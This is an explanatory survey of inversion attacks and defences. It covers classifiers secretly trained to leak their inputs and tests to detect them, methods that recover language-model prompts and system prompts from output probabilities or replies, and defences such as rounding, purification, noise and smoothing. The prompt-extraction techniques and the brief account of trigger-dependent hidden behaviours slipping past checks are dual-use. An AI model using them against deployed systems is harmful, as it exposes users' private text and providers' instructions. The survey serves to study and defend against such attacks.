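Uncertainty in the scores is a more promising sign of a leaky classifier. If a classifier involves no randomness, the information its output carries about the input equals the output's entropy, or unpredictability. A leaky classifier's output has to carry more information, and Malekzadeh and colleagues found that its individual predictions also tended to be less certain. For the UTKFace age classifiers, the average uncertainty of a prediction was 0.48 bits for the ordinary classifier and 0.63 for the leaky one. But the provider can suppress this sign by penalising uncertainty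 during training, which lowered the leaky classifier's average to 0.36 bits. Its outputs still revealed race 82% of the time, and its accuracy on age was 81.6%.

Malekzadeh and Gündüz propose a different test, which is to train the classifier a little further on its stated task alone. A classifier trained only for that task should already be close to the best solution, so the extra training should hardly change it. A leaky classifier is a compromise between doing the task and revealing its input, so the extra training should move it away from that compromise.

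The tester takes a small set of labelled examples, trains the classifier on them briefly, and compares its outputs before and after. The comparison uses cosine similarity C, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional and lower when they point in different directions. The suspicion score, averaged over the test inputs, is

v = (1 − C) / 2,

and the researchers treat a classifier as probably leaky if v is above 0.01. For example, suppose the logits for one input are (4, 1, 0) before the extra training and (4, 2, 0) afterwards. The cosine similarity is 0.976 and v is 0.012, just over the limit, although the label has not changed.

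They compare outputs because weights can be misleading. Reordering the filters inside a network changes its list of weights but not what it computes.

In tests on five datasets, the outputs of ordinary classifiers mostly stayed very close to the originals. The outputs of leaky classifiers moved further from them, especially when reconstruction had more weight. The difference was clearest on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where a few rounds of training were enough to show it. Leaking also reduced accuracy most on these datasets, so the test works best where accuracy and reconstruction conflict most.

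The threshold leaves little margin for error. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had a similarity of about 0.98, which gives a v of 0.01, equal to the threshold. The researchers also chose the threshold from the same experiments they used to demonstrate the method, so its error rate on other classifiers is unknown.

An honest provider could fail the test if, for example, it stopped training early, compressed the classifier to fit on a phone, added noise to protect the training data, or trained on people who differ from those in the tester's examples. The tester must also know the stated task and its loss function, have labelled data of the right kind, and be able to retrain the classifier. Malekzadeh and Gündüz say the method can work even when users can't see inside the classifier, as with encrypted inference, but someone would still have to do the extra training.

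A dishonest provider might pass the test. The test assumes that leaking moves a classifier away from the best solution for its task, but a task can have many equally good solutions, some of which leak. The overall level of the logits is an obvious place to hide information, because the classification loss for multi-class tasks doesn't depend on that level, so extra training doesn't directly push it to change. A provider that knew about the test could also train the classifier to resist small amounts of further training. The researchers describe their method as an initial effort and did not test it against such a provider.

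Leaks that appear only for certain inputs would be even harder to find. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a paper about checking the work of companies that customise AI models for clients, describes hidden behaviours that pass normal quality checks because they need a particular trigger. A classifier that leaked only when a photograph contained some unusual feature could behave normally on every example a tester tried.

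The test also can't help against a provider that doesn't alter the classifier. In the best face result from Yang's group, the classifier was ordinary, with no second training goal to detect, but the attacker had more data. The reconstructions were as accurate as those from the rigged classifier.

### Removing the leak or measuring it

A user who suspects a hidden function might try to damage it without finding it, for example by pruning the network, which sets its smallest weights to zero. Malekzadeh and colleagues found that pruning less than half of the weights did not significantly reduce accuracy on the stated task, but the outputs still revealed the secret well. Pruning more than half reduced both the accuracy and how well the outputs revealed the secret.

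Training a replacement doesn't reliably help either. In knowledge distillation, a user trains their own classifier, the student, to copy the probabilities that the provider's classifier, the teacher, assigns to the user's unlabelled data. The researchers gave the student half as many parameters per layer as the teacher and no information about the secret attribute. When the teacher was a smile detector that revealed gender 92.7% of the time, the student's outputs still revealed it 91.6% of the time. With the confidence method, the rate fell more, from 94.1% to 85.7%.

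An auditor could measure what a classifier's outputs reveal without knowing what the provider intended. Malekzadeh and colleagues suggest that regulators run classifiers on test data labelled with sensitive attributes and check whether the outputs predict those attributes. To test whether whole inputs can be reconstructed, an auditor could train an inversion network on the outputs and compare its error with that of always guessing the mean input. Either test would also detect a classifier that reveals too much by accident.

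An audit finds only the attributes the auditor thinks to look for. The provider usually has the best data, and people may not be able to see the hidden attribute in the input. The 2021 paper cites research in which neural networks recognised patients' race from chest X-rays and CT scans, which clinical experts could barely do. An auditor who relied on those experts to decide what a scan might reveal would probably not have tested for race.

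## Can a prompt be recovered from a language model's output probabilities?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses the text so far to assign a probability to each token that could come next, so it is a classifier with one class for every token in its vocabulary. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its output at each step is a confidence vector with 32,000 entries. The private input is the prompt.

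An attacker may want to recover either the system prompt or the user's own text. The system prompt is the set of instructions that a company offering a chatbot usually puts in front of whatever the user types, and a user may want to read it. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting where the user's text is the target. In this setting, called distributed inference, several computers each run some of a model's layers, and whoever operates the last one sees the reply but not the prompt.

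### The first inverter

Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, were the first to try to recover a prompt from output probabilities. They first tested whether next-token probabilities still depend on words much earlier in the text. They took 100 Wikipedia passages, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the probabilities before and after. Far from the replaced word, the probabilities of the likeliest tokens were nearly the same, but many bits of the full probability vector differed. Much of the information about the replaced word was in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens, just as AlexNet's small scores held most of the information about the red apple.

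Their inversion network was T5-base, a text-to-text model with 222 million parameters. T5 takes a sequence of vectors with 768 numbers each. The researchers took the logarithms of the 32,000 probabilities, cut the list into 42 pieces of that length, and passed each piece through a small network. T5 processed the 42 results as if they were words and generated a guess at the prompt. The researchers trained it on pairs of prompts and probability vectors from a collection of 2.33 million prompts, holding out 1% for testing.

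They scored the guesses in several ways. Exact match is the share of prompts recovered perfectly. Token F1 combines the share of guessed tokens that are in the prompt with the share of the prompt's tokens that are in the guess. If six of a guess's eight tokens are in a ten-token prompt, the shares are 75% and 60%, and F1 is 67%. BLEU compares runs of consecutive words, so it also depends on word order.

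| Model and prompts | Exact match | BLEU | Token F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, held-out prompts | 26.6% | 59.2 | 77.8% |
| Llama 2 Chat, held-out prompts | 23.4% | 58.3 | 75.8% |
| Llama 2 Chat, coding requests | 8.2% | 44.4 | 73.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless requests | 6.6% | 25.6 | 54.2% |

A later attack more than doubled the exact-match rate, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. The held-out prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, which probably explains part of the gap between the second row and the last two.

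A reconstructed prompt can read convincingly and have a high overlap score but still get important details wrong. One prompt asked whether John Steinbeck, whose *Of Mice and Men* appeared in 1937, won the Nobel Prize that year. The inverter returned a similar question with J. D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye*, 1951 and the Pulitzer Prize in their place. *The Catcher in the Rye* did appear in 1951, so the year evidently came from T5's training.

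Morris and colleagues also considered services that return less than the full vector. Some let users add a bias to the logit of a chosen token. Suppose the likeliest token has a log-probability of −1 and another token has −6. Any bias above 5 added to the second token's logit makes it the likeliest, so an attacker who sees only the likeliest token can find this gap by trying larger and smaller biases. Doing this for every token recovers the whole vector, but 16 trials for each of 32,000 tokens would take about half a million queries.

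The inverter did poorly when the researchers removed even a modest part of the probability vector. They apparently removed it only at test time, so the result doesn't show how well an inverter trained on truncated vectors would do. Another inverter, trained on the model's written replies instead of its probabilities, recovered no prompts exactly.

### Compressing 32,000 probabilities

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, made the attack much stronger by exploiting redundancy in the probabilities. A language model's final layer produces a hidden state h, a list of D numbers. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, D is 4,096. The logit of each token i is a weighted sum of those numbers, wᵢ · h, so the probabilities give the same kind of equation that the bank used against logistic regression:

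ln(pᵢ / pₖ) = (wᵢ − wₖ) · h.

Unlike the bank, which often had too few equations, the attacker here has 31,999 equations for 4,096 unknowns, so 4,096 independent log-ratios determine the full vector.

For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, (h₁, h₂), and its logits are h₁, h₂, h₁ + h₂ and 0. If the hidden state is (1, 2), the probabilities are 0.087, 0.237, 0.644 and 0.032. Dividing each of the first three probabilities by the fourth and taking natural logarithms gives 1, 2 and 3. The third value is always the sum of the first two, so the attacker can drop it without losing information.

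An attacker who doesn't know the weights can't calculate h, but the log-ratios are h multiplied by a fixed matrix, and an inversion network can learn to use them directly. The chosen tokens must give independent equations. Nazir and colleagues used D + 100 randomly chosen tokens because the first D tokens included some whose weights were nearly redundant.

This reduction makes it practical to use more than one step of the model's reply. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attacker would need roughly 4,600 probabilities per step instead of 100,277, so 21 steps would require fewer probabilities than one step did before.

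1. The model replies to the hidden prompt, choosing the likeliest token at each step.
2. At every step, the attacker collects the log-probabilities of the same fixed set of tokens and converts them to log-ratios.
3. A small network adjusts each list of log-ratios to the size that T5 accepts.
4. T5 reads the lists in order and writes a guess at the prompt.

Later steps help because different parts of a reply often relate to different parts of the prompt. In one example, the inverter could recover "afraid" only once the model had produced "fear". The link was less obvious for "felt", which became recoverable when the model produced "have".

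### Recovery by model, length and type of prompt

This table gives the share of prompts that Nazir and colleagues recovered exactly. The second column shows how many steps of each reply the inverter used in training and then in the attack.

| Model | Steps (training, attack) | Held-out prompts | Coding requests | Helpful-and-harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 Chat | 1, 1 | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
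| Llama 2 Chat | 16, 16 | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 16, 32 | 45.4% | 56.7% | 9.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 32, 64 | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |
| Llama 2 | 16, 32 | 51.2% | 48.1% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 16, 32 | 32.6% | 21.6% | 5.1% |

The second and third rows use the same inverter. Giving it 32 steps instead of 16 more than doubled its success on coding requests, although it had never trained on replies that long.

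Plain Llama 2 is easier to attack than the chat version because it tends to repeat its prompt. The best hand-written request to reveal the prompt recovered 61.5% of coding prompts from it, more than the inverter did, but the researchers chose that request after seeing the results. No hand-written request recovered any prompt exactly from Llama 2 Chat.

System prompts were much harder to recover. On two collections of them, the inverter's token F1 was 38% and 34%, rising to 51% and 44% after the researchers fine-tuned it on 50 examples from each. Nazir and colleagues think system prompts are harder because chat training teaches models not to reveal them. The inverter's unfamiliarity with system prompts probably matters too, since fine-tuning on so few examples helped. Length may also matter, because Ye and colleagues found in their own attack that longer prompts were generally harder to recover.

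The inverter also depends heavily on the model it was trained on. When Nazir and colleagues applied one trained on Llama 2 Chat to Mistral 7B, token F1 was 38% on the held-out prompts, compared with 61% for an older inverter that uses only replies. An attacker who can't collect training examples from the target model may therefore do better with replies alone than with output probabilities.

### When the attacker sees only the reply

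A written reply contains only the label chosen at each step, without scores. To infer the prompt from such a reply, Ye and colleagues reuse the target model. They train an encoder to convert the reply into vectors that the model accepts in place of an ordinary prompt, and the model then generates a guess at the original prompt. They first train the encoder to produce similar vectors for different replies to the same prompt, then to produce vectors from which the model generates the correct prompt. The attacker needs the model's parameters, which is realistic for open models.

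The attack recovered 10.4% of user prompts for Llama 2 Chat exactly, with a token F1 of 66%, averaged over eight datasets. The older reply-based inverter recovered 4.0%. For system prompts, the attacker had eight replies to work with but recovered only two of 500 exactly (0.4%). OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the recovered prompts 94 out of 100 for closeness to the originals. An attacker can therefore learn the gist of a system prompt without recovering its exact wording, and the gist may be all a competitor needs.

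*PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write backwards. The method starts the target model from each token in its vocabulary, lets it continue for up to 256 tokens, and reverses the results. Trained on this reversed text, the new model learns to predict each token from those that follow it in the original. After fine-tuning on 400 real prompts with their replies, the new model can read a reply from end to beginning and continue into the prompt. The method requires neither the target's parameters nor its probabilities.

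For replies from Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, Suhail and colleagues report an "exact" score of 64.8% and a token F1 of 63.6%. These can't be the measures defined above, because a perfectly recovered prompt has an F1 of 100%, so the average F1 can't be lower than the share of perfect recoveries. The scores may count tokens in the right position. The older reply-based inverter scored much lower (25.4% and 21.0%) but did slightly better on three measures of overlap and meaning. The new method seems better at getting the wording in the right place, but it doesn't clearly recover more of the content.

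### Do different prompts always give different probabilities?

A language model computes its next-token probabilities from the hidden state at the prompt's last token. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never give the same hidden state at that position. The theorem covers models of the usual design that read text from left to right, with a limit on prompt length. It assumes that the weights start at random and then change through any finite number of ordinary training steps.

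The proof treats every setting of the weights as a point in a space. For two different prompts, it expresses the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the weights.

1. This distance is an analytic function of the weights, which means roughly that it is extremely smooth. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, x² + y² − 1 is zero only on a circle, which has no area.
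2. The distance is not zero everywhere, because one can choose weights that copy the first token where the prompts differ into the final hidden state.
3. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same state.
4. A training step can stretch or bend a region of the space, but can't flatten it into a set with no volume, so training doesn't create collisions either.

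The number of possible prompts is finite, so the result holds for all pairs of prompts at once. Someone can still build an exception by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding, the vector that represents a token inside the model.

In tests on 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion comparisons per model turned up no two identical states.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, sketch how to extend the argument from hidden states to next-token probabilities. The remaining operations, including softmax, are also analytic, so the same argument works if at least one setting of the weights gives the two prompts different probabilities. They construct a setting in which the two prompts have different most likely next tokens.

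Prompts are separate points rather than a continuum, so a few precise values can identify one of a limited set of inputs, as with the two numbers packed into 0.2781. Recovering a prompt is therefore consistent with image classifiers having many hidden directions.

### Why uniqueness doesn't make recovery easy

The theorem guarantees a unique answer but gives no efficient way to find it from the last hidden state or the probabilities. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about 10⁴⁵ ten-token prompts are possible. An attacker who has the hidden state at every position can recover such a prompt one token at a time, in at most 320,000 trials, but that is activation inversion, not recovery from output probabilities. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) suggests calling a model invertible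 only if it is feasible to find and run the inverse.

Nazir and colleagues doubled exact recovery by using probability vectors from 64 steps instead of one. If the first vector already identifies the prompt, later vectors add no information, because the model computes them from the same prompt without any randomness. The one-step inverter must then have missed much of the information in the first vector.

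Hu and colleagues found a similar gap when they tried to recover a system prompt from sampled replies, as a way to detect hidden influences in training data. They told a model to love a particular animal and collected 10,000 replies in which it continued sequences of numbers. With unlimited replies, only the true prompt gives them the highest average log-probability. The search first optimised a prompt of continuous vectors, then had the model put it into words and kept the wordings that fitted the replies best. In 18 of 20 runs, the result named the right animal. But its average loss was 0.437, compared with 0.410 for the true prompt, so the search had not found the best prompt.

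### Rounded, truncated and sampled outputs

The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, while computers store rounded ones. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows about 2⁶⁷⁸⁷⁵ different prompts of 4,000 tokens. Some of these prompts must therefore share a hidden state, although nearly all of them would be nonsense.

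Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, gives a condition under which rounding is harmless. Let m be the smallest distance between any two hidden states in a set of prompts. Rounding each of the D numbers to a multiple of δ moves a state by at most δ√D / 2. If that is less than m/2, two states can't meet, so the prompts remain distinguishable whenever

δ < m / √D.

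In one test, Nikolaou and colleagues found a smallest distance of 0.62 between prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. With D = 4,096, any rounding step below about 0.0097 would keep those prompts distinct. Von Strauss rounded the hidden states of about 100,000 texts and found no collisions at 8 bits but a small number at 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found none at 4 bits, but they rounded the model's weights. Rounding the weights changes the function but doesn't restrict its outputs to a coarse grid.

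Rounding probabilities to two decimals removes far more information, since it turns almost all of the 32,000 entries into zeros. The theorem does not cover that output, the top five probabilities or a single reply. Ye and colleagues give the example of the prompts "3-1" and "1+1", which both produce the reply "2".

### Checking a guess

Exact recovery is a realistic goal for text but not for photographs. A guessed token is either right or wrong, while a reconstructed photograph nearly always differs from the original in some pixels.

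An attacker with access to the model can also check a guessed prompt by submitting it and comparing the outputs. If the attacker can reproduce the original conditions closely enough that rounding differences don't matter, a match across the language model's full probability vector is strong evidence that the whole prompt is right. For an image classifier with only ten scores, a match is weak evidence. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used the same kind of check on GPT-2's hidden states. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated mismatch differed by about ten orders of magnitude between correct and incorrect recoveries, so the attacker could spot failures without knowing the original.

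The check is weaker when the attacker has only a reply. Suhail and colleagues ran their recovered prompts through the model and compared the new replies with the originals to see whether the prompts had the same effect. A different prompt can pass that test, and with random sampling, even the true prompt can produce a different reply.

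## Which defences protect the input, and at what cost?

Private training and encryption don't limit what an output reveals about the input, so a defence against test-time inversion has to change the output. A provider can protect its users from one another by altering the scores it returns, but if the provider is the attacker, the victim's own device has to alter the scores before the provider sees anything.

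An attacker can respond to any defence by running auxiliary data through the defended classifier and training a new inversion network on the altered outputs, or by collecting several outputs for the same input and combining them.

| What the defence does | If the attacker retrains on defended outputs | If the attacker sees repeated outputs for one input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Releases less | The missing information stays missing | Nothing new, because the output is the same |
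| Reshapes the scores | The attacker may undo some or all of the change | Nothing new, if the reshaping involves no randomness |
| Adds random noise | The noise still limits every attacker | The limit weakens with each fresh output |
| Keeps the label constant around each input | Nearby inputs stay indistinguishable | Mostly nothing new, except near a class boundary |

### Releasing less

The simplest defence is to return only a label, a few top scores or rounded scores. A phone that runs the classifier can do this as easily as a provider. An attacker can retrain the inversion model to make better use of the remaining output, as the 2019 inversion attack showed with truncated outputs, but this can't restore what the service never sent. The attacker gets more information from different photographs of the same person, or from slightly altered copies of one photograph, but not from the same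 photograph submitted again.

Releasing only a label also limits how much a classifier can leak if its provider deliberately trained it to hide a secret in its outputs. A ten-class label carries at most 3.3 bits, and the provider can use those bits for a secret only by returning some wrong labels.

Rounding protects people much less when their photographs get substantial scores for more than one class. Scores of (0.9991, 0.0006, 0.0003) round to (1.00, 0.00, 0.00), which reveals nothing beyond the label. But scores of (0.483, 0.331, 0.186) round to (0.48, 0.33, 0.19), and an attacker can still calculate the differences between the logits to within about 5%.

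This defence prevents the recipient from using the scores to measure uncertainty. A device could partly meet that need by sending the label with a yes-or-no warning of low confidence, which adds at most one bit of information.

### Purified scores

*Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that keeps the confidence scores but tries to remove the detail that an inversion network uses. A second network, the purifier, compresses each confidence vector from the classifier and expands it into a new one. Compression keeps the common patterns and loses the rest, so the scores for different inputs in a class become more alike.

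During training, a third network plays the attacker and tries to reconstruct the inputs from the purified scores. The purifier learns to minimise

(change in the scores) + a · (error on the label) − b · (attacker's reconstruction error),

where a and b set the importance of each goal. The minus sign rewards the purifier when the reconstructions are poor. After training, the provider discards the third network.

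| Data | Inversion error, undefended | Inversion error, purified | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, purified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaceScrub faces | 0.0114 | 0.0448 | 77.7% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.4357 | 1.4941 | 95.9% | 95.8% |
| Purchase100 shopping records | 0.1426 | 0.1521 | 84.4% | 84.2% |

Purification barely reduced the classifier's accuracy and changed its scores by less than 5.5%. On faces, it raised the inversion error fourfold, equivalent to a fall in PSNR from 19.4 to 13.5 dB. On the other two datasets, the error rose by only 4% and 7%. The CIFAR-10 errors are weak evidence in any case. If the pixels were scaled to a variance of 1, as is common, guessing the mean would give an error of about 1, and the attack had already failed before purification.

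Yang and colleagues also tried releasing only the label and adding random noise. Both weakened the attack somewhat, but they distorted the scores far more.

Training against a practice attacker partly prepares the purifier for a real attacker who retrains, but doesn't guarantee protection. When the researchers gave the practice attacker a smaller or larger network, the error on faces stayed between 0.0448 and 0.0463. They didn't change the real attacker's network, so the test doesn't show how well a stronger attacker would do.

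A purifier is a fixed function, so it removes information only where it maps different confidence vectors to the same output. If it moves top scores of 0.90 and 0.70 to 0.81 and 0.79, a retrained network can learn to spread them apart again. Rounding both to 0.8 would remove the difference permanently.

### Spoiling the attacker's training data

Zhou and colleagues discuss purification but test a different way to alter scores. In their defence, the provider adds a small change to every confidence vector, designed to make an inversion network trained on the altered vectors learn badly.

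To decide how to alter the classifier's scores, the provider trains its own inversion network as a stand-in for the attacker's. It calculates how that network's weights would have to change to make its reconstructions of private images worse, then adjusts the scores until training on them pushes the weights in roughly that direction. The top class stays the same, so the classifier's accuracy doesn't fall.

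On a FaceScrub classifier for 100 people, the changes averaged only 0.0034 in size. The share of reconstructions that a classifier assigned to the same person as the original fell from 32.3% to 5.1%, and the reconstruction error rose by 12%.

The protection depended on the attacker using a network like the stand-in. When the attacker's network had one more layer, the match rate fell only from 33.7% to 20.5%. When the attacker used a diffusion model on MNIST, the match rate fell from 79.3% to 68.6%, but the reconstruction error also fell, so the defence helped the attacker by that measure.

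Zhou and colleagues also considered attackers who know about the defence and try to disrupt it by adding noise to the altered scores or applying softmax to them again. Both methods made the attack less effective. They argue that attackers can't recover the original scores because they receive only altered outputs.

That argument applies to a curious user but not to someone with a copy of the classifier, such as the provider or a person who has extracted it from a phone. The defence works mainly by disrupting the attacker's training, but this attacker can calculate unaltered scores for auxiliary data and train an inversion network on them. They can then apply the network to the victim's scores, which differ very little from the originals.

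In the same experiments, one rival defence defeated the inversion network, but the output still revealed the class. This defence made much larger random changes to the scores while preserving their order. It cut the match rate to 20.6% on MNIST and 20.0% on Fashion-MNIST, which is chance level for classifiers with five classes. The service still returned the right label for 99.98% of the digits. An attacker with typical pictures of the five digits could have used the label alone to choose the right digit almost every time.

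### Noise with a guarantee

A guarantee has to cover attacks that nobody has tried yet. Tian and Tandon (2024), in *Inference Privacy*, define one for the input to a finished classifier. Let M be a process that runs the classifier and includes some randomness. M satisfies inference privacy if, for any two inputs x₁ and x₂ within distance α of each other, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x₁) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(x₂) ∈ S].

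The inequality is the one from differential privacy, but it compares two inputs instead of two training sets. A looser version adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side. If α is unlimited, the guarantee covers every pair of inputs and becomes local differential privacy, which lets a classifier's answers vary little from one input to another.

The noise required depends on the classifier's Lipschitz constant μ, the largest ratio of a change in the scores to the change in the input that caused it. If two inputs are within α of each other, their scores differ by at most μα. In the L1 norm, these distances are sums of absolute differences.

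Suppose the device adds Laplace noise to each score. The probability density of a noise value z is proportional to exp(−|z|/b), where b is the scale of the noise. For a noisy output s,

(density of s given x₁) / (density of s given x₂) = exp[(‖s − F(x₂)‖₁ − ‖s − F(x₁)‖₁) / b].

By the triangle inequality, the difference in the brackets is at most the distance between F(x₁) and F(x₂), which is at most μα. The ratio is therefore never more than exp(μα/b). The guarantee allows exp(ε), so the device needs

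b = μα / ε.

With μ = 1, α = 0.5 and ε = 1, the scale is 0.5. With μ = 10 it is 5, which would hide the differences between most logits. One sentence in the paper wrongly states that a less sensitive model needs more noise, but the formula and a later passage both show the opposite.

An attacker can't defeat the guarantee by retraining, because anything computed from the noisy scores obeys the same inequality. Repeated outputs weaken it because their ε values add up. Ten independent outputs at ε = 1 give a total of 10, which raises the permitted ratio, exp(ε), from 2.72 to about 22,000. A device could reuse the noise whenever someone resubmits a photograph, but a cropped copy would still need new noise.

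Tian and Tandon have the user add the noise, either to the scores or to the input. Adding noise to the input works with any classifier, even one that the provider runs, and doesn't require knowing μ. For the same classifier, it usually lowers accuracy more than adding noise to the scores, because the classifier has to classify a noisy image.

The cost was measured with Gaussian noise and L2 (ordinary) distance. This table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1. The second classifier's design keeps μ at or below 1.

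| Method | Almost no noise | ε = 10 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise on the photograph, standard network retrained on noisy pictures | 93.3% | 93.1% | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| Noise on the scores, low-sensitivity network | 71.6% | 71.4% | 60.6% | 15.5% |

At ε = 1, the standard network's accuracy was only 26.9% without the retraining. Its Lipschitz constant was too large for noise on the scores to be practical. The low-sensitivity network tolerated noise on its scores better, but its accuracy was more than 20 points lower than the standard network's before any noise was added.

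The guarantee also covers only tiny changes to a photograph. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.1 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture changes each by 0.0018, less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Two unrelated CIFAR-10 photographs are roughly 20 apart. Extending a guarantee to a larger distance multiplies ε by the same factor, so ε = 1 at a distance of 0.1 becomes about 200 at a distance of 20, which is too large to give any protection. The guarantee therefore covers hiding which of two nearly identical pictures the victim submitted, but not hiding what the picture shows.

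It might still make reconstructions worse in practice. Tian and Tandon measured only accuracy and ran no reconstruction attack.

The guarantee works better for records with a few meaningful numbers. If a classifier takes an age scaled so that 100 years equals 1, an α of 0.1 hides differences of up to ten years. For text, the result depends on the distance measure. "Uninformed" and "uniformed" differ by one letter but have unrelated meanings, so a guarantee based on spelling would hide the wrong differences.

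### The same label for every nearby input

*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a guarantee that other researchers developed against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. A robustness certificate guarantees that every input within a radius R of a given input receives the same label. An attacker who sees only the label can't use it to tell the victim's input from any of those neighbours.

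The certificates in the experiments may be wrong up to 1% of the time, so an attacker who has to choose between the true input and a neighbouring one would be right at most 50.5% of the time.

The service obtains the certificate through randomised smoothing. It makes many copies of the input, adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If the winning class receives at least a share p₁ of the votes in the long run, and no other class receives more than p₂, then

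R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)].

With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Ye and colleagues used the same relation in their label-only attack to estimate how far a photograph was from its class boundary. Here the service uses it to keep that boundary away from the input. The service doesn't have to retrain the classifier, but has to run it hundreds or thousands of times per query.

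Jin and colleagues ran their test on a classifier that labels insurance customers as high-risk or not. The attacker knows everything about a high-risk customer except their age. The attacker submits the known facts with different ages and looks for the youngest age that still gives "high-risk". The search stops at 60, so the result is a range from that age to 60.

| Smoothing noise σ | Median age range left to the attacker | Accuracy |
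| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.5 years | 100% |
| 0.1 | 23.4 years | 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 27.7 years | 92.9% |
| 1.0 | 30.0 years | 84.2% |

Without a defence, the attacker typically learns that a customer is at least 36, compared with at least 30 under the strongest protection. That protection widened the range of possible ages by six and a half years but lowered accuracy by almost 16 points. The lightest smoothing didn't widen the range at all. Using more noisy copies improved both privacy and accuracy. With σ at 1.0, going from 1,000 copies to 5,000 widened the range from 28.4 to 30.0 years and raised accuracy from 82.0% to 84.2%.

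The attacker in this test queried the smoothed classifier, so the result already accounts for an attacker adapting to the defence. The attacker could still learn something from repeated outputs when the input is near a boundary, because the majority can change from one set of noisy copies to the next. In the age test, the service could also decline to answer when the vote was too close, which it did for 3.6% of inputs at the strongest setting. An attacker can infer from a refusal that the input is near a boundary.

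Smoothing adds much less protection for a stranger's photograph. An attacker who sees only a label already has to choose among all the pictures in the class, and smoothing only shifts the class boundary. It helps most when the attacker knows nearly everything else about the input, as in the age test. The guarantee wouldn't apply if the service released the vote shares as scores.

In a second experiment, the attacker used only labels to search for the faces of 100 people in a classifier's training set. Smoothing cut the success rate from 73% to 21% while accuracy stayed at 98.4%. Private training reached a similar rate, 17%, only when accuracy fell to 61.7%, and even then ε was in the millions, too large to guarantee meaningful privacy.

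The researchers used the attack's recommended settings. The attack makes small changes to a picture and checks whether the label changes, and smoothing suppresses those label changes. An attacker might do better with larger changes to the picture.

### Do defences for training data carry over?

Most research on inversion defences is about stopping attackers from recovering faces in a training set. Two studies from late 2026 show how easily such a defence can block one attack without removing the information that attack was designed to recover.

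The November study, *Confidently Wrong*, examined three defences that change how the provider trains the classifier. BiDO makes the network's internal features depend less on the input, MIDRE blanks out random parts of the training pictures, and negative label smoothing alters the target scores in a way that encourages extreme confidence. All three made the classifier overconfident on faces of people outside the training set, raising its average top score from 0.42 without a defence to 0.60, 0.88 and 0.90.

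This false confidence stalls the attacker's search, which starts from an artificial face that doesn't look like the target and tries to raise the target's score. If that score is already close to 1, it can barely rise, and the search stops far from the target's real face. The signal guiding the search is weak even without a defence. In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) found that most of it points in directions that don't correspond to realistic faces.

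The researchers tested this explanation by dividing all the logits by a constant, called the temperature, before softmax. A higher temperature makes the scores less extreme and leaves every label unchanged. Raising it on defended classifiers increased the attack's success from below 30% to 84%. Lowering it on an undefended classifier cut success from 90% to 56%.

A face-recognition system with one of these defences may confidently identify a stranger as someone it was trained to recognise. Some other defences in the study reduced the attack's success without causing the same overconfidence.

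Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, had shown a month earlier that small changes to the attack can get past many of these defences. They changed a standard attack's loss function and made its initial steps ten times larger. On FaceScrub, this multiplied the attack's success rate by 1.16 to 6.59 for every training method but one.

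| How the provider trained the classifier | Standard attack | Best of the standard and adapted attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| MIDRE | 45.6% | 70.4% |
| Negative label smoothing | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| Mixup | 48.8% | 90.6% |

Mixup trains the classifier on blends of two pictures, with their labels blended to match. *Confidently Wrong* recommends it as a defence without false confidence, because attacks succeeded least often against it in seven of eight comparisons. On FaceScrub it cut attack success from 85.9% to 10.9%. But that study ran the attacks with their published loss functions. The 90.6% success rate that Smith and colleagues obtained makes the recommendation doubtful, although the two studies trained their classifiers differently and their results differed even for the standard attack.

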